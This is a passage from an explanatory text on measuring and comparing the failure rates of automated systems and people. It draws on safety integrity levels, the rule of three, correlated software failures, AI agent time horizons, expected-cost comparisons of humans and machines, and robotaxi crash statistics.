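| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

A demand is an occasion when the system has to act. A shutdown system does nothing for years and then has to work once, so its failure rate per demand is more informative than its rate over time. Flight controls work all the time, so engineers state their failures per hour. Multiplying a failure rate per demand by the frequency of demands gives a failure rate over time. If a shutdown system misses one gas leak in 1,000 and the plant has one leak every ten years, it will miss a leak about once in 10,000 years. With a leak every week, it will miss one about every 19 years.

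The table covers only dangerous failures. A shutdown caused by paint fumes costs money but leaves the compressor in a safe state, so a system could meet SIL 4 and still stop the plant every time painters worked there.

For large airliners, regulators require that any failure likely to destroy the aircraft be "extremely improbable", which they interpret as about one in a billion per flight hour. They based this limit on the accident record. Airliners had suffered about one serious accident per million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of these were due to the aircraft's systems, or one per 10 million hours. The regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures of this kind and divided by 100 to get the limit for each. If a fleet flies 10 million hours a year, any given type of failure at the permitted rate will occur about once a century.

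The calculation works only if the manufacturer correctly identifies which failures would be catastrophic. Boeing did not class an unwanted activation of MCAS as catastrophic, because it expected pilots to respond with an existing procedure. According to van Paassen and colleagues, the faulty sensor that triggered MCAS also set off so many alarms that the pilots were busy diagnosing them when MCAS began to act.

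How low the failure rate must be depends on how many decisions the system makes and how much damage each failure does. An email filter that handles a billion legitimate messages a day and wrongly discards one in 10,000 will lose 100,000 a day, and most users will put up with it. If a program with the same error rate sets insulin doses for a hospital group that gives 50,000 a day, it will get five wrong each day on average. Whether either system is acceptable also depends on how many mistakes people would make in its place.

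### Demonstrating a low rate

Suppose an automated system has completed n trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of such a clean record is

(1 − p)^n

To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, statisticians set this probability to 5% and solve for p. For small p, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−pn), so pn = −ln 0.05, which is about 3. The upper bound is therefore

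p ≈ 3/n

According to the rule of three, if a system passes n tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. After 300 clean tests of the shutdown system, the engineers can say with 95% confidence that it fails less than 1% of the time, but they cannot say that it never fails. If its failure rate were above 1%, the chance of 300 clean tests in a row would be less than 5%. A single failure in the n tests raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

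To show that a system fails no more than once in a billion hours, the rule requires three billion hours of operation without a failure. That would take one machine about 340,000 years, or 1,000 machines about 340 years each.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) made a similar calculation at NASA for a system allowed one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. They found that testers would wait more than a million years on average to see one failure, or 114 years if they tested 10,000 copies at once.

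They also examined a quicker method, in which programmers repair each bug as they find it and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, a program's failure rate per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 by the sixth stage of repair. Flight software that handles ten inputs a second would need a rate of about 3 in 10^15 to meet the target. If the trend continued, the programmers would reach that rate after removing 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

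Systems that make decisions infrequently are easier to test. If a system handles one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's million years of testing shrink to 1.3 years. For one input a month, they shrink to 16 days. But testers must also be able to check each answer quickly, so this helps most with decisions that are easy to check.

Driving is harder to test because deaths are rare for the distance driven. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same statistics to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*. US drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three, driverless cars would have to go 275 million miles without a death to show that they are at least as safe. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8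 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Robotaxis have since built up their own crash record, and less serious crashes are common enough to give results much sooner.

Engineers accept these limits. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4 while recognising how difficult it is to demonstrate very high reliability that way. Bev Littlewood, a specialist in software reliability, concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability levels anyone can scientifically justify are "relatively modest". Aviation regulators require more rigorous development and checking the more harm a software fault could do, but they do not ask for a measured failure rate. So for the most critical systems, "a low probability of failure" is partly a judgement about how people built the system, and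 testing alone cannot provide the evidence for it.

### Copies that fail together

The rule of three assumes independent trials, and so does the usual reason for installing a backup. Suppose three computers calculate the same command and the aircraft obeys the majority. If each is wrong once in a million calculations, independently of the others, at least two will be wrong together about three times in a trillion. Butler and Finelli put the risk of this happening during an hour's flight, with one calculation a second, at about one in 100 million. If the errors are not independent, the formula does not apply, and the risk could be as high as one in 100.

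Hardware failures are plausibly independent if the computers have separate power supplies and casings, but every copy of a program has the same bugs. Three identical copies will give the same wrong answer to the same input, so a vote among them won't catch the error. Some engineers therefore had separate teams write different programs for the same task. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had programmers write 27 versions of a program and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, but they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Programmers given the same problem tend to find the same parts difficult.

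Testing may not reveal the problem. In another of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours. A team that ran the system for 100 years would probably never see a joint failure. It might then conclude that the versions were independent and estimate a failure rate hundreds of times too low.

Shared faults also change the pattern of harm. If 1,000 gas plants each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of a failed shutdown in any year, and the failures are independent, about one plant fails each year. If the failures instead come from one flaw in software that all the plants run, all 1,000 fail together about once every 1,000 years. The average number of failures is the same, but no emergency service could deal with 1,000 at once. Robodebt had a shared fault of this kind, since it applied one wrong assumption to every file.

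For the same reason, a large number of tests can provide less information than it seems to. A thousand cars driven through the same dry summer cover many miles, but only in that summer's conditions. Survey statisticians make a rough correction by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of trials that share the same conditions and r is the correlation between their outcomes. If 1,000 trials share one set of conditions and r is only 0.01, they provide about as much information as 91 independent trials. If none of the trials fails, the correction raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 0.3% to 3.3%. Organisations that run thousands of copies of one AI model, or use a second copy to review the first one's work, have to make this correction too.

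### AI agents and the length of tasks

AI agents fail far more often than flight computers, so researchers can measure their failures directly. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, first estimates how long each test task takes a human expert. It then fits a curve that predicts an agent's success rate from the length of the task, as its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which the predicted success rate is 50%.

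METR updated its estimates on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The models still did worse than people on work that requires judgement rather than a checkable answer.

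Few organisations would delegate a decision to a system that fails half the time. To estimate the task length for a higher success rate, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, with minutes measured by how long a person would need. Success then declines like the radioactivity of a decaying element:

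S(t) = 0.5^(t/h)

Here t is the length of the task and h is the time horizon. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Setting S(t) to 0.99 gives t = h × ln 0.99 / ln 0.5, or about h/69. If h is 40 hours, the agent reaches 99% only on tasks of up to about 35 minutes. Ord suggested that this pattern would arise if a task consisted of many steps and failing any one of them meant failing the task. It would also mean that the agents were poor at recovering from mistakes.

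In February 2026 Ord abandoned the constant rate. A reanalysis of METR's data had fitted a more flexible curve, in which the exponent t/h becomes (t/h)^k. If k is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if k is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. Most agents had a k of about 0.6, as Ord reports in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. For an agent with a 40-hour horizon, the two versions give very different answers:

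| Success rate required | Longest task if k = 1 | Longest task if k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| 80% | 13 hours | 6 hours |
| 90% | 6 hours | 1.7 hours |
| 99% | 35 minutes | 2 minutes |

If the failure rate falls as a task goes on, more of the failures come early, so the agent would do worse on short tasks than it would at a constant rate. It would do better on very long ones, succeeding on an 80-hour task 35% of the time instead of 25%. METR's own type of curve fits the data slightly better still, and its estimate of the task length at which the agent succeeds 99% of the time is about 20 times higher than the falling-rate estimate. Ord concluded that estimates of this length are "deeply uncertain".

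A falling curve does not even show that agents become less likely to fail as they work. Suppose that, at every length, some tasks suit the agent and others don't. Most of the long tasks it completes will be ones that suit it, so its success rate will decline slowly with length even if its chance of failing stays constant within each task. Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a constant failure rate, or even a rising one, could produce the same curves as a falling one.

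Running the agent several times on the same task provides better evidence. If the failure rate is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed in all four runs of a one-hour task as in one run of a four-hour task. Requiring four successes out of four would then make the time horizon four times shorter. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which the horizon became only about 2.3 or 2.4 times shorter. In Zhao's model, this suggests that the failure rate rises during a task, the opposite of Ord's conclusion.

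All these interpretations assume that the first hour of a long task is as easy as a one-hour task. Zhao tested this with chains of simple arithmetic in which each step uses the previous result. In one experiment, an open model, Qwen3-8B, attempted 24-step and 48-step versions of the same 100 problems, eight times each. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version, but in only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. Three more experiments, one with a different model, showed the same effect. The largest part of it came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. These models are small and the task is artificial, but the result supports Wang and colleagues' advice to split long tasks, provided that each part comes with only the information it needs.

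The time horizon is also uncertain. METR's January 2026 task suite contained 228 tasks, only 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (March 2026), METR's Ajeya Cotra put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by a researcher writing as ErnestScribbler, found that plausible errors in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

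The time a task takes a person is an uneven measure of how hard it is for a machine. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems, while longer ones become steadily harder. Any formula that extrapolates from a week down to a few minutes therefore has to cover a range in which task length barely affects difficulty.

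A company that needs 99% success on half-hour tasks should therefore test the agent on half-hour tasks of the kind it will do. By the rule of three, 300 varied tasks without a failure would be enough, which is feasible if somebody can check the results. The company has to repeat the test whenever the developer replaces the model, because the earlier results came from a different system.

### Right on one try, wrong on the next

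It also matters whether the agent succeeds every time it meets the same kind of case. Suppose two AI models each answer 97% of a set of easy questions correctly on a single try. The first always fails on the same 3%. The second has a 3% chance of failing on each try at any question. If a tester asks every question five times and counts only those that a model gets right every time, the first model still scores 97%, but the second scores 0.97^5, or about 86%.

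It takes more than one round of the same questions to tell these models apart, because the first model makes the same mistakes in every round and the second makes different ones.

If a manager tried each question once and then automated only the ones the model had answered correctly, the first model would make no more errors. The second would still get about 3% of those questions wrong, and nobody could predict which ones.

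## Comparing the expected cost of a human and a machine

A hospital group whose insulin program gets five doses a day wrong should keep the program if its nurses would get fifty wrong, but not if they would get two wrong. Even a low failure rate has to be compared with that of the best available alternative. The comparison should also include how much harm the errors do, because five large overdoses can do more harm than fifty doses that are slightly too small.

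Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed a way to make this comparison when the job is to detect a dangerous condition, such as a gas leak. A person or machine doing this job can miss a real danger or raise a false alarm when there is none. The method requires the rates of both errors for the person and for the machine, the probability that danger is present, and the costs and benefits of wrong and right decisions. In a simplified form, the expected cost of one decision is

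p·m·C_miss + (1 − p)·f·C_false

Here p is the probability that a case is dangerous, m is the share of dangerous cases that the decision-maker misses, and f is the share of safe cases that set off a false alarm. C_miss and C_false are the costs of the two errors. The formula can omit correct decisions if each cost is the difference between getting a case wrong and getting it right. If a leak costs $10 million when the operator misses it and $50,000 in lost production when the operator catches it, C_miss is $9.95 million.

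Let the subscripts H and M stand for human and machine. The machine has the lower expected cost if

p·m_M·C_miss + (1 − p)·f_M·C_false < p·m_H·C_miss + (1 − p)·f_H·C_false

Collecting the misses on one side and the false alarms on the other gives

p·(m_H − m_M)·C_miss > (1 − p)·(f_M − f_H)·C_false

The left side is the value of the extra dangers that the machine catches, and the right side is the cost of its extra false alarms. A machine that makes fewer errors of both kinds wins whatever the costs are. If it misses less but raises more false alarms, it wins when

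C_miss / C_false > [(1 − p) / p] × [(f_M − f_H) / (m_H − m_M)]

### An invented example

Suppose the gas plant has to judge unusual detector readings, and one in 1,000 comes from a dangerous leak, so p is 0.001. The operator misses 10% of the leaks and shuts the compressor down for 0.1% of the harmless readings. The machine misses 1% of the leaks but shuts the compressor down for 1% of the harmless readings. These figures are invented. The table shows the expected results over a million readings for the operator, the machine and two policies that need no judgement.

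| Policy | Missed leaks | False alarms | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator decides | 100 | 999 | 1,099 |
| The machine decides | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |
| Never shut down | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Always shut down | 0 | 999,000 | 999,000 |

The machine catches 90 more leaks than the operator but raises 8,991 more false alarms, or about 100 for each extra leak. It is therefore the better choice if a missed leak costs more than about 100 false alarms, even though it makes nine times as many errors. The number of errors is a poor basis for choosing a policy, because never shutting down would produce the fewest errors but miss every leak.

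If a miss cost less than about 1.1 times as much as a false alarm, the crude policy of ignoring the readings would be best for the plant. If it cost more than about 99,000 times as much, the other crude policy, shutting down at every unusual reading, would be best, which may mean that nobody should run the plant. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) similarly notes that a checker could catch every error by rejecting everything if false alarms had no limit or cost.

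Real detectors can show the same pattern. *An Evaluation of the Factors Affecting 'Poacher' Detection with Drones* compared people and software that searched 1,400 drone images for human figures. The people missed 331 figures and raised 226 false alarms, while the software missed 132 and raised 1,089. By these counts, the software is better if a miss does more than about 4.3 times as much harm as a false alarm. That ratio is rough because correct detections (4,205 for the people and 4,007 for the software) and misses do not add up to the same number of figures for both.

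The people spent about 35 hours on the images. The software needed a few minutes, and somebody then spent up to two hours recording its results. The formula covers only errors, so a park service would have to add these labour costs for both the people and the software. It would also have to consider its own terrain, because the software raised far more false alarms in the images with the most rocks.

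### When some of the dangers are unfamiliar

The gas plant's error rates so far apply to the kinds of leak that its designers planned for. Now let a share u of the dangerous cases be unanticipated events. Suppose the machine misses 90% of these and the operator misses 30%, which are again invented figures. The overall miss rates become

machine: 0.01(1 − u) + 0.9u = 0.01 + 0.89u

operator: 0.10(1 − u) + 0.3u = 0.10 + 0.20u

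If a miss costs 1,000 times as much as a false alarm and u is zero, the machine's errors cost a fifth as much as the operator's. The machine's advantage shrinks as u rises and disappears at about 12%. Above 13%, the operator misses fewer leaks and raises fewer false alarms than the machine, so the operator's errors cost less however much a miss costs.

This result depends heavily on the two invented miss rates. If the machine missed 50% of the unfamiliar leaks instead of 90%, it would remain the better choice until u reached 28%. If the machine still missed 90% but the operator missed 60%, the limit would be 21%. Cummings's preference for people in changing environments therefore rests on assumptions about how common unfamiliar cases are, how badly machines handle them, and how much better people do. The calculation also leaves out harmless unfamiliar cases, such as the paint fumes, which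 would raise the false-alarm rates.

*Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* made a similar adjustment for a method of detecting computer attacks that its inventors expected to raise no false alarms. The method worked only against certain types of attack, and one of the inventors had no estimate of how many it would detect. The evaluators assumed that 60% of attacks were of those types and that the method would detect half of them, or 30% of all attacks. Under the same assumptions, a test using only those types would have shown a detection rate of 50%.

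### Estimating the probabilities

Whether the person or the machine has the lower expected cost can change with p, even if neither gets any better. If one reading in 100 came from a dangerous leak, instead of one in 1,000, the machine in the example would need a miss to cost only about 10 times as much as a false alarm. *Data Science for Extubation Prediction and Value of Information* tested this sensitivity for a model that predicts whether a patient can manage without a breathing tube. Published failure rates for removing the tube range from 2% to 47%, and the rate at the hospital in the study was about 7%. The model was most valuable at a rate of about 7.1% and worth using only between 1.5% and 25%, so a hospital with much sicker patients could be worse off using it.

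A low p also means that many alarms will be false. In the gas plant, only 9% of the machine's alarms would come from real leaks, compared with 47% of the operator's. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* reports that well over half of the alarms may be false in some systems that warn air traffic controllers of conflicts between aircraft. People who supervise such a system may learn to ignore it.

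Operators can estimate p from a running system if someone checks a sample of cases, including cases that set off no alarm. *From Alarms to Probabilities*, which concerns faults in vibrating machinery, uses stratified review, in which reviewers check samples from groups with different alarm scores, and corrects the estimate for reviewers' mistakes. Suppose reviewers label 5% of a random sample as faulty, and earlier tests showed they recognise 90% of real faults but also label 2% of sound machines as faulty. The true share of faults is then (0.05 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02), or about 3.4%.

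Estimating u is harder, because nobody can list the events that the designers failed to foresee. The plant could search its records for past leaks and count those outside the design conditions. If it found 25 dangerous leaks, all within the design conditions, the rule of three would put the upper bound on u at 12%, which is roughly where the operator becomes the better choice. At one leak per 1,000 readings, the plant would need 25,000 readings to collect that many. Even then, a new supplier or a change of climate could introduce dangers that are missing from the records.

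Error rates can also be hard to measure because a decision may make it impossible to observe whether it was wrong. A US judge who demands cash bail, a deposit that an arrested person must pay before release, cannot find out how that person would have behaved without it. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, dealt with this problem in an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge saw a recommendation in about half of 1,891 cases, chosen at random. The recommendation was based on a risk score calculated from the person's age and criminal history. Since the researchers could not observe every outcome, they calculated upper and lower limits for the difference between the judge's and the algorithm's error rates.

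The researchers then applied the expected-cost formula, with the cost of a miss set to 1. A miss was a release without bail after which the person failed to appear in court or committed a crime. A false alarm was bail for someone who would have done neither. The judge was the better choice if unnecessary bail cost at least 1.63 times as much as a missed court appearance. When the researchers counted only new violent crimes as misses, the judge was better if this cost ratio was at least 0.35. Below those values the evidence was inconclusive. The algorithm was not clearly better at any ratio between 0.01 and 100.

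A language model, Llama 3, also recommended unnecessary bail more often than the judge imposed it. These are interim results from one county, which Ben-Michael and colleagues present as an illustration of their method. Llama 3 is also far weaker than the models of late 2026. But the experiment shows that researchers can compare a judge and an algorithm without first agreeing on exactly how harmful each kind of error is.

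### Who sets the costs

A county can decide how many unnecessary bail orders it will accept to prevent one missed court date, but the error harms the person who stays in jail because they cannot afford the deposit. In the Dane County data, the algorithm's excess of unnecessary bail orders was particularly large for non-white people. The formula adds up all the errors, so it gives the same total whether they are spread evenly or fall mostly on one group. In Robodebt, too, the government counted the money it recovered, while recipients spent their time searching for old payslips and had no say in how much that time was worth.

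Whether the operator or the machine should decide can depend on whose losses the owner counts. Suppose a false alarm at the gas plant costs $50,000 and a missed leak costs $10 million, of which the owner pays $4 million and the neighbours bear the rest in injuries and damage. If the owner counts only the company's losses, a miss costs 80 times as much as a false alarm, and the operator should decide. If the owner also counts the neighbours' losses, the ratio rises to 200, and the machine should decide. The formula doesn't determine whose losses to count, but regulation and liability law can make the owner include the neighbours' losses.

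Even a cost that looks obvious may leave out some of the harm. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) points out that when a driverless train watches for people on the track, a false alarm may cause only unnecessary braking and a delay. But the paper also cites studies in which false alarms damaged people's performance and their trust in a system more than misses did. In another study it cites, on detecting faults, an AI system sometimes missed the fault and highlighted a sound area in the same case. The two errors did more harm in combination than they did separately, so adding their costs, as the formula does, would underestimate the harm.

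The harm from an error can change within seconds. Inagaki calculated expected losses for an aircraft whose engine-failure alarm goes off during take-off. The pilots should abort if the aircraft is below its decision speed (V1), and should otherwise continue the take-off and make an emergency landing. They have only a second or two to decide, and the alarm may be false or they may misread the situation. Inagaki proved that under these assumptions neither the pilot nor the computer should always decide. The pilot should have authority well below V1. Close to V1, the computer should have authority if the pilot might hesitate, because a late decision is then so harmful. At speeds in between, the answer depends on the situation.

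Irreversible errors need separate treatment. The cost of a reversible error, such as wrongly shutting down a compressor that takes hours to restart, is the harm it does in the meantime plus the cost of undoing it. An irreversible error, such as one that kills somebody, does permanent harm and may also remove any chance to learn from it and decide better next time. Expected cost is an average, so it is a poor guide for anyone who might not survive the worst result. A one-in-1,000 chance of losing $1 billion has the same expected cost as a certain loss of $1 million, but a company worth $500 million should not treat them as equal. For the same reason, the average understates the danger of a software flaw shared by 1,000 gas plants.

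### Criteria other than the average

Sheridan and Parasuraman also discuss criteria other than expected value. One is minimax, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. For a single reading at the gas plant, minimax gives no reason to prefer the operator or the machine, because either could miss a leak and the worst outcome is the same explosion. The only way to rule out that outcome is to shut down the plant every time.

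Minimax is more useful when the uncertainty is about one of the inputs. Suppose a miss costs as much as 1,000 false alarms, and the plant's engineers know only that u is between 0 and 20%. The table gives the total cost over a million readings, measured in false alarms. Regret is the extra cost of making the wrong choice.

| Who decides | Cost if u = 0 | Cost if u = 20% | Worst cost | Largest regret |
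|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 101,000 | 141,000 | 141,000 | 81,000 |
| Machine | 20,000 | 198,000 | 198,000 | 57,000 |

The engineers could agree on every number in the table and still disagree about whether to put the operator or the machine in charge. Minimax favours the operator, whose worst cost is lower. Minimax regret, which picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, favours the machine, because the operator would cost much more than the machine if unfamiliar leaks turned out to be rare. Expected cost also favours the machine if the engineers consider every value in the range equally likely, but it favours the operator if their best guess is 15%.

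Ben-Michael and colleagues looked for a rule that would replace the judge's decision with the algorithm's only if this reduced errors even under the least favourable assumption about unobserved outcomes. The rule they found followed the algorithm only for people with many risk factors and lowered the worst-case error rate by just 0.4 percentage points. This caution is reasonable when the existing decision-maker is known to be good, but it can keep a poor one in place merely because the evidence for a better alternative is incomplete.

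Another approach is to limit one error rate and minimise the other. A plant that accepts false alarms on at most 0.5% of harmless readings would have to reject the machine in the example, however many leaks it caught. Engineers often prefer limits because they do not have to put a value on a life. But anyone who keeps that limit and lets 90 more leaks go undetected has implicitly decided that those leaks matter less than 8,991 shutdowns.

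### Separating failure from harm

None of these methods describes what happens between a machine's mistake and its consequences. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, add this step by splitting the expected loss into three factors:

E[Loss] = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

P(F) is the probability that the system fails. P(H | F, A) is the probability that a failure leads to harm, given the level of automation A, from 0 to 1. E[S | H] is the average severity of the harm. If a program wrongly recommends keeping the compressor running, an operator who has to approve the recommendation may notice the mistake, but if the program acts by itself, the mistake takes effect unless somebody steps in. Better software would reduce P(F), and an approval step or an emergency stop would reduce P(H | F, A).

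Srivastava and Sah score a system on its authority to decide, how difficult it is to override and how slowly people notice its failures. Its level of automation, A, is the highest of the three scores, so a system that asks for approval can still be highly automated if nobody would notice its mistakes in time. They also prove that P(H | F, A) equals the probability that somebody or something carries out the faulty output, if every faulty output that is carried out does harm. An organisation can estimate that probability, for instance by planting errors and counting how many are carried out.

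Their main case is Knight Capital, a US trading firm. On 1 August 2012 it installed new software with a configuration error that reactivated old code, and it lost $440 million in 45 minutes. Most of the other numbers in their analysis are not measurements:

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | $440 million | Public record |
| Level of automation | 0.9 | Srivastava and Sah's judgement |
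| Probability that a failure causes harm | 0.9 | Set to the same value as the level of automation |
| Largest possible loss | $500 million | Their estimate |
| Probability of failure per software release | 0.98 | Calculated from the other figures |

The 0.98 is not a credible estimate of how often Knight's releases failed, because it comes from treating one loss as the average over many releases. It also depends on the assumed maximum loss. If Knight could have lost $1 billion, the same calculation would give 0.49. Srivastava and Sah estimate that stronger oversight would have cut the expected loss to $74 million, and better testing to $45 million, but both figures rest on further assumptions about how well the measures would have worked. They argue that organisations spend too much on improving models and too little on oversight, but in their example testing reduces the expected loss slightly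 more than oversight does.

A second, stylised example concerns a lender with 1,000 applications a month. The system fails on 3% of them, and each harmful failure costs $50,000. With little human oversight, 85% of failures cause harm, so the expected loss is $1,275,000 a month. If reviewers catch 85% of the failures, the loss falls to $225,000. The reviewers cost $100,000, so the lender gains $950,000 a month.

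This calculation leaves out the reviewers' own mistakes. If reviewers wrongly overturned 5% of the 970 decisions the system gets right each month, or about 49, a cost of about $20,000 per mistake would erase the gain. Sheridan and Parasuraman's method would include these errors, because it counts false alarms by the person as well as the machine.

The omission also affects the advice on high-stakes decisions. High stakes are a reason to keep a person in charge only if the person prevents more harm than they cause. In Srivastava and Sah's framework, however, greater severity always favours less automation, because the framework assumes that human oversight can only remove harm. McDaniel's rules for fighter cockpits similarly reserved the higher levels of automation for less critical functions. In Sheridan and Parasuraman's method, a higher cost of missing a danger favours the person or the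 machine, depending on which misses less. In the gas plant with only familiar leaks, the machine misses less.

The framework also assumes that the level of automation does not affect how often the system fails. Srivastava and Sah acknowledge that this may be false even for Knight, where heavy automation may have discouraged testing. They leave validation to future work, which they estimate would need data on more than 500 incidents from several industries, at least 75 of them involving little automation, and a count of the systems that ran without incident. A single organisation could start sooner by logging the failures its staff catch. If a lender found 30 failures in a month and its reviewers had stopped 24 of them, its estimate of P(H | F, A) would be 20%. The true figure would be higher if some failures had gone unnoticed.

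## How automated systems respond to events nobody planned for

In the gas plant example, the choice between the operator and the machine depended on how many leaks were unfamiliar and how many of those the machine missed. Those figures were made up, but Cummings's second premise is that changing settings produce events the machine was not built for, which implies that the real figures are high. City traffic is a good test of this premise because it changes every second and driverless taxis now work in it on a large scale.

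Unanticipated events differ from ordinary variety because nothing in a system's preparation covers them. In almost every game, a chess program meets a position that nobody has played before, but the pieces and the rules are always the same. Pedestrians never cross a junction in quite the same pattern twice, yet most patterns resemble thousands of earlier ones. This kind of variety is hard to capture in written rules, which is why many of the algorithms that Cummings called brittle could not handle it. Training on millions of examples prepares a machine for it fairly well.

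### Noticing, responding and learning

Dealing with an event nobody planned for can require three abilities: noticing that the situation is outside the design conditions, responding with an acceptable action that nobody prepared, and learning from the event by changing something so that the next one of its kind goes better.

A person or machine may be able to notice an unplanned event, respond to it well or record it for others without being able to do all three. An operator who smells paint and cancels the shutdown but doesn't log it leaves the next shift to work it out again. A driver who brakes for a dark shape on the road responds well without recognizing that it is a sofa. A machine that can only notice unplanned events may still be safe to use if it can enter a safe state and wait for help.

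The table shows how the three abilities work in three kinds of system when paint fumes reach the gas detector. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and in most systems they stay fixed during use.

| System | Noticing | Responding | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Only if somebody wrote a check that the fumes happen to fail | Applies the rule for gas, or a default such as shutting down | Engineers rewrite the rules |
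| Trained model with fixed weights | Only if engineers added a test for unusual inputs | Treats the fumes like whatever they most resemble in the training examples | Engineers add examples and retrain the model |
| AI agent with tools | Can compare the reading with other evidence, such as the maintenance diary | Can try something new, such as asking the gatehouse whether painters are on site | Can keep notes for later, while its weights stay the same |

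A brittle system's performance collapses just outside the conditions it was designed for, instead of declining gradually. A fixed-rule system is usually brittle because its rules omit a necessary check. For example, the rules for MCAS did not check whether an aircraft that was supposedly stalling was also climbing and gaining speed.

In a trained model the cause is less visible. A typical classifier calculates a score for each category and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

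P(category i) = e^(s_i) / Σ e^(s_j)

Here s_i is the score for category i, and the sum runs over all categories. Suppose the only categories are "leak" and "no leak", and paint fumes produce scores of 6 and 1. The model then reports a 99.3% probability of a leak. It has no category for "neither", so the high figure means only that the fumes look more like a leak than like clean air. Engineers can add a separate test that measures how far an input lies from the training examples, but that test can also raise false alarms and miss real dangers.

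An agent can do much better because it can look for reasons the reading might be wrong, but the reason it finds may be mistaken. If a pipe leaks on a night when the diary lists painters, an agent might attribute the reading to them and cancel a shutdown that the simplest rule would have carried out correctly.

### When the input data change

Many unplanned events are gradual changes in the data that a system receives. Statisticians describe the cases that a system meets by a joint probability:

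P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

Here x is the input, such as a detector reading, and y is the correct answer, such as whether there is a leak. The distinction matters because different changes need different remedies.

The inputs to a system can change while the correct answer for each input stays the same. If engineers trained a model on summer readings, winter humidity may push the readings into a range where the model has few examples. Its answers there may be poor, and the remedy is to collect winter examples.

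The dangers can also become more or less common. If ageing pipes raise the share of dangerous readings at the gas plant from one in 1,000 to one in 100, half of the machine's alarms will be real instead of 9%, even though its error rates haven't changed. The operators only need to know the new probability and take the alarms more seriously, without retraining the machine.

The hardest change to notice is one in P(y | x), when the same input starts to indicate a different outcome. If the plant switches to a gas that ignites at a lower concentration, a reading that used to be harmless may be dangerous, even though it can look ordinary. An engineer can detect unusual inputs without knowing the right answers, but can detect this kind of change only by finding out what happened afterwards or by knowing about the new gas.

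### The robotaxi crash record

Robotaxis combine trained models, which recognise objects and predict their movements, with written limits on what the car may do. Remote staff advise the car when its software is uncertain, but they do not normally steer it. In ordinary driving, nobody approves the car's decisions, so it operates far above level 6.

Waymo, the largest US operator, compares its cars with human drivers in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. By the end of June 2026, the cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The counts in the table are rounded, and the human column shows how many crashes average drivers would be expected to have over the same distance in the same places.

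| Crashes involving | Human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| An injury in a crash with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| An injury in a crash with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |

The comparison counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. Waymo's figures come from reports that US law requires driverless-car operators to file, and the human figures come from police records and estimates of the distance people drive. Crash rates differ between neighbourhoods, so the company's researchers give more weight to human crash rates in the areas where its cars drive most. They also raise the human injury figure to account for the 32% of injury crashes between human drivers that they assume are never reported to police.

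Without that last adjustment, which favors Waymo, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, but Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74% lower. Chance is not a plausible explanation either. If the true average for such a distance were as high as nine serious crashes, which is still far below 58, there would be only about a 2% chance of seeing three or fewer.

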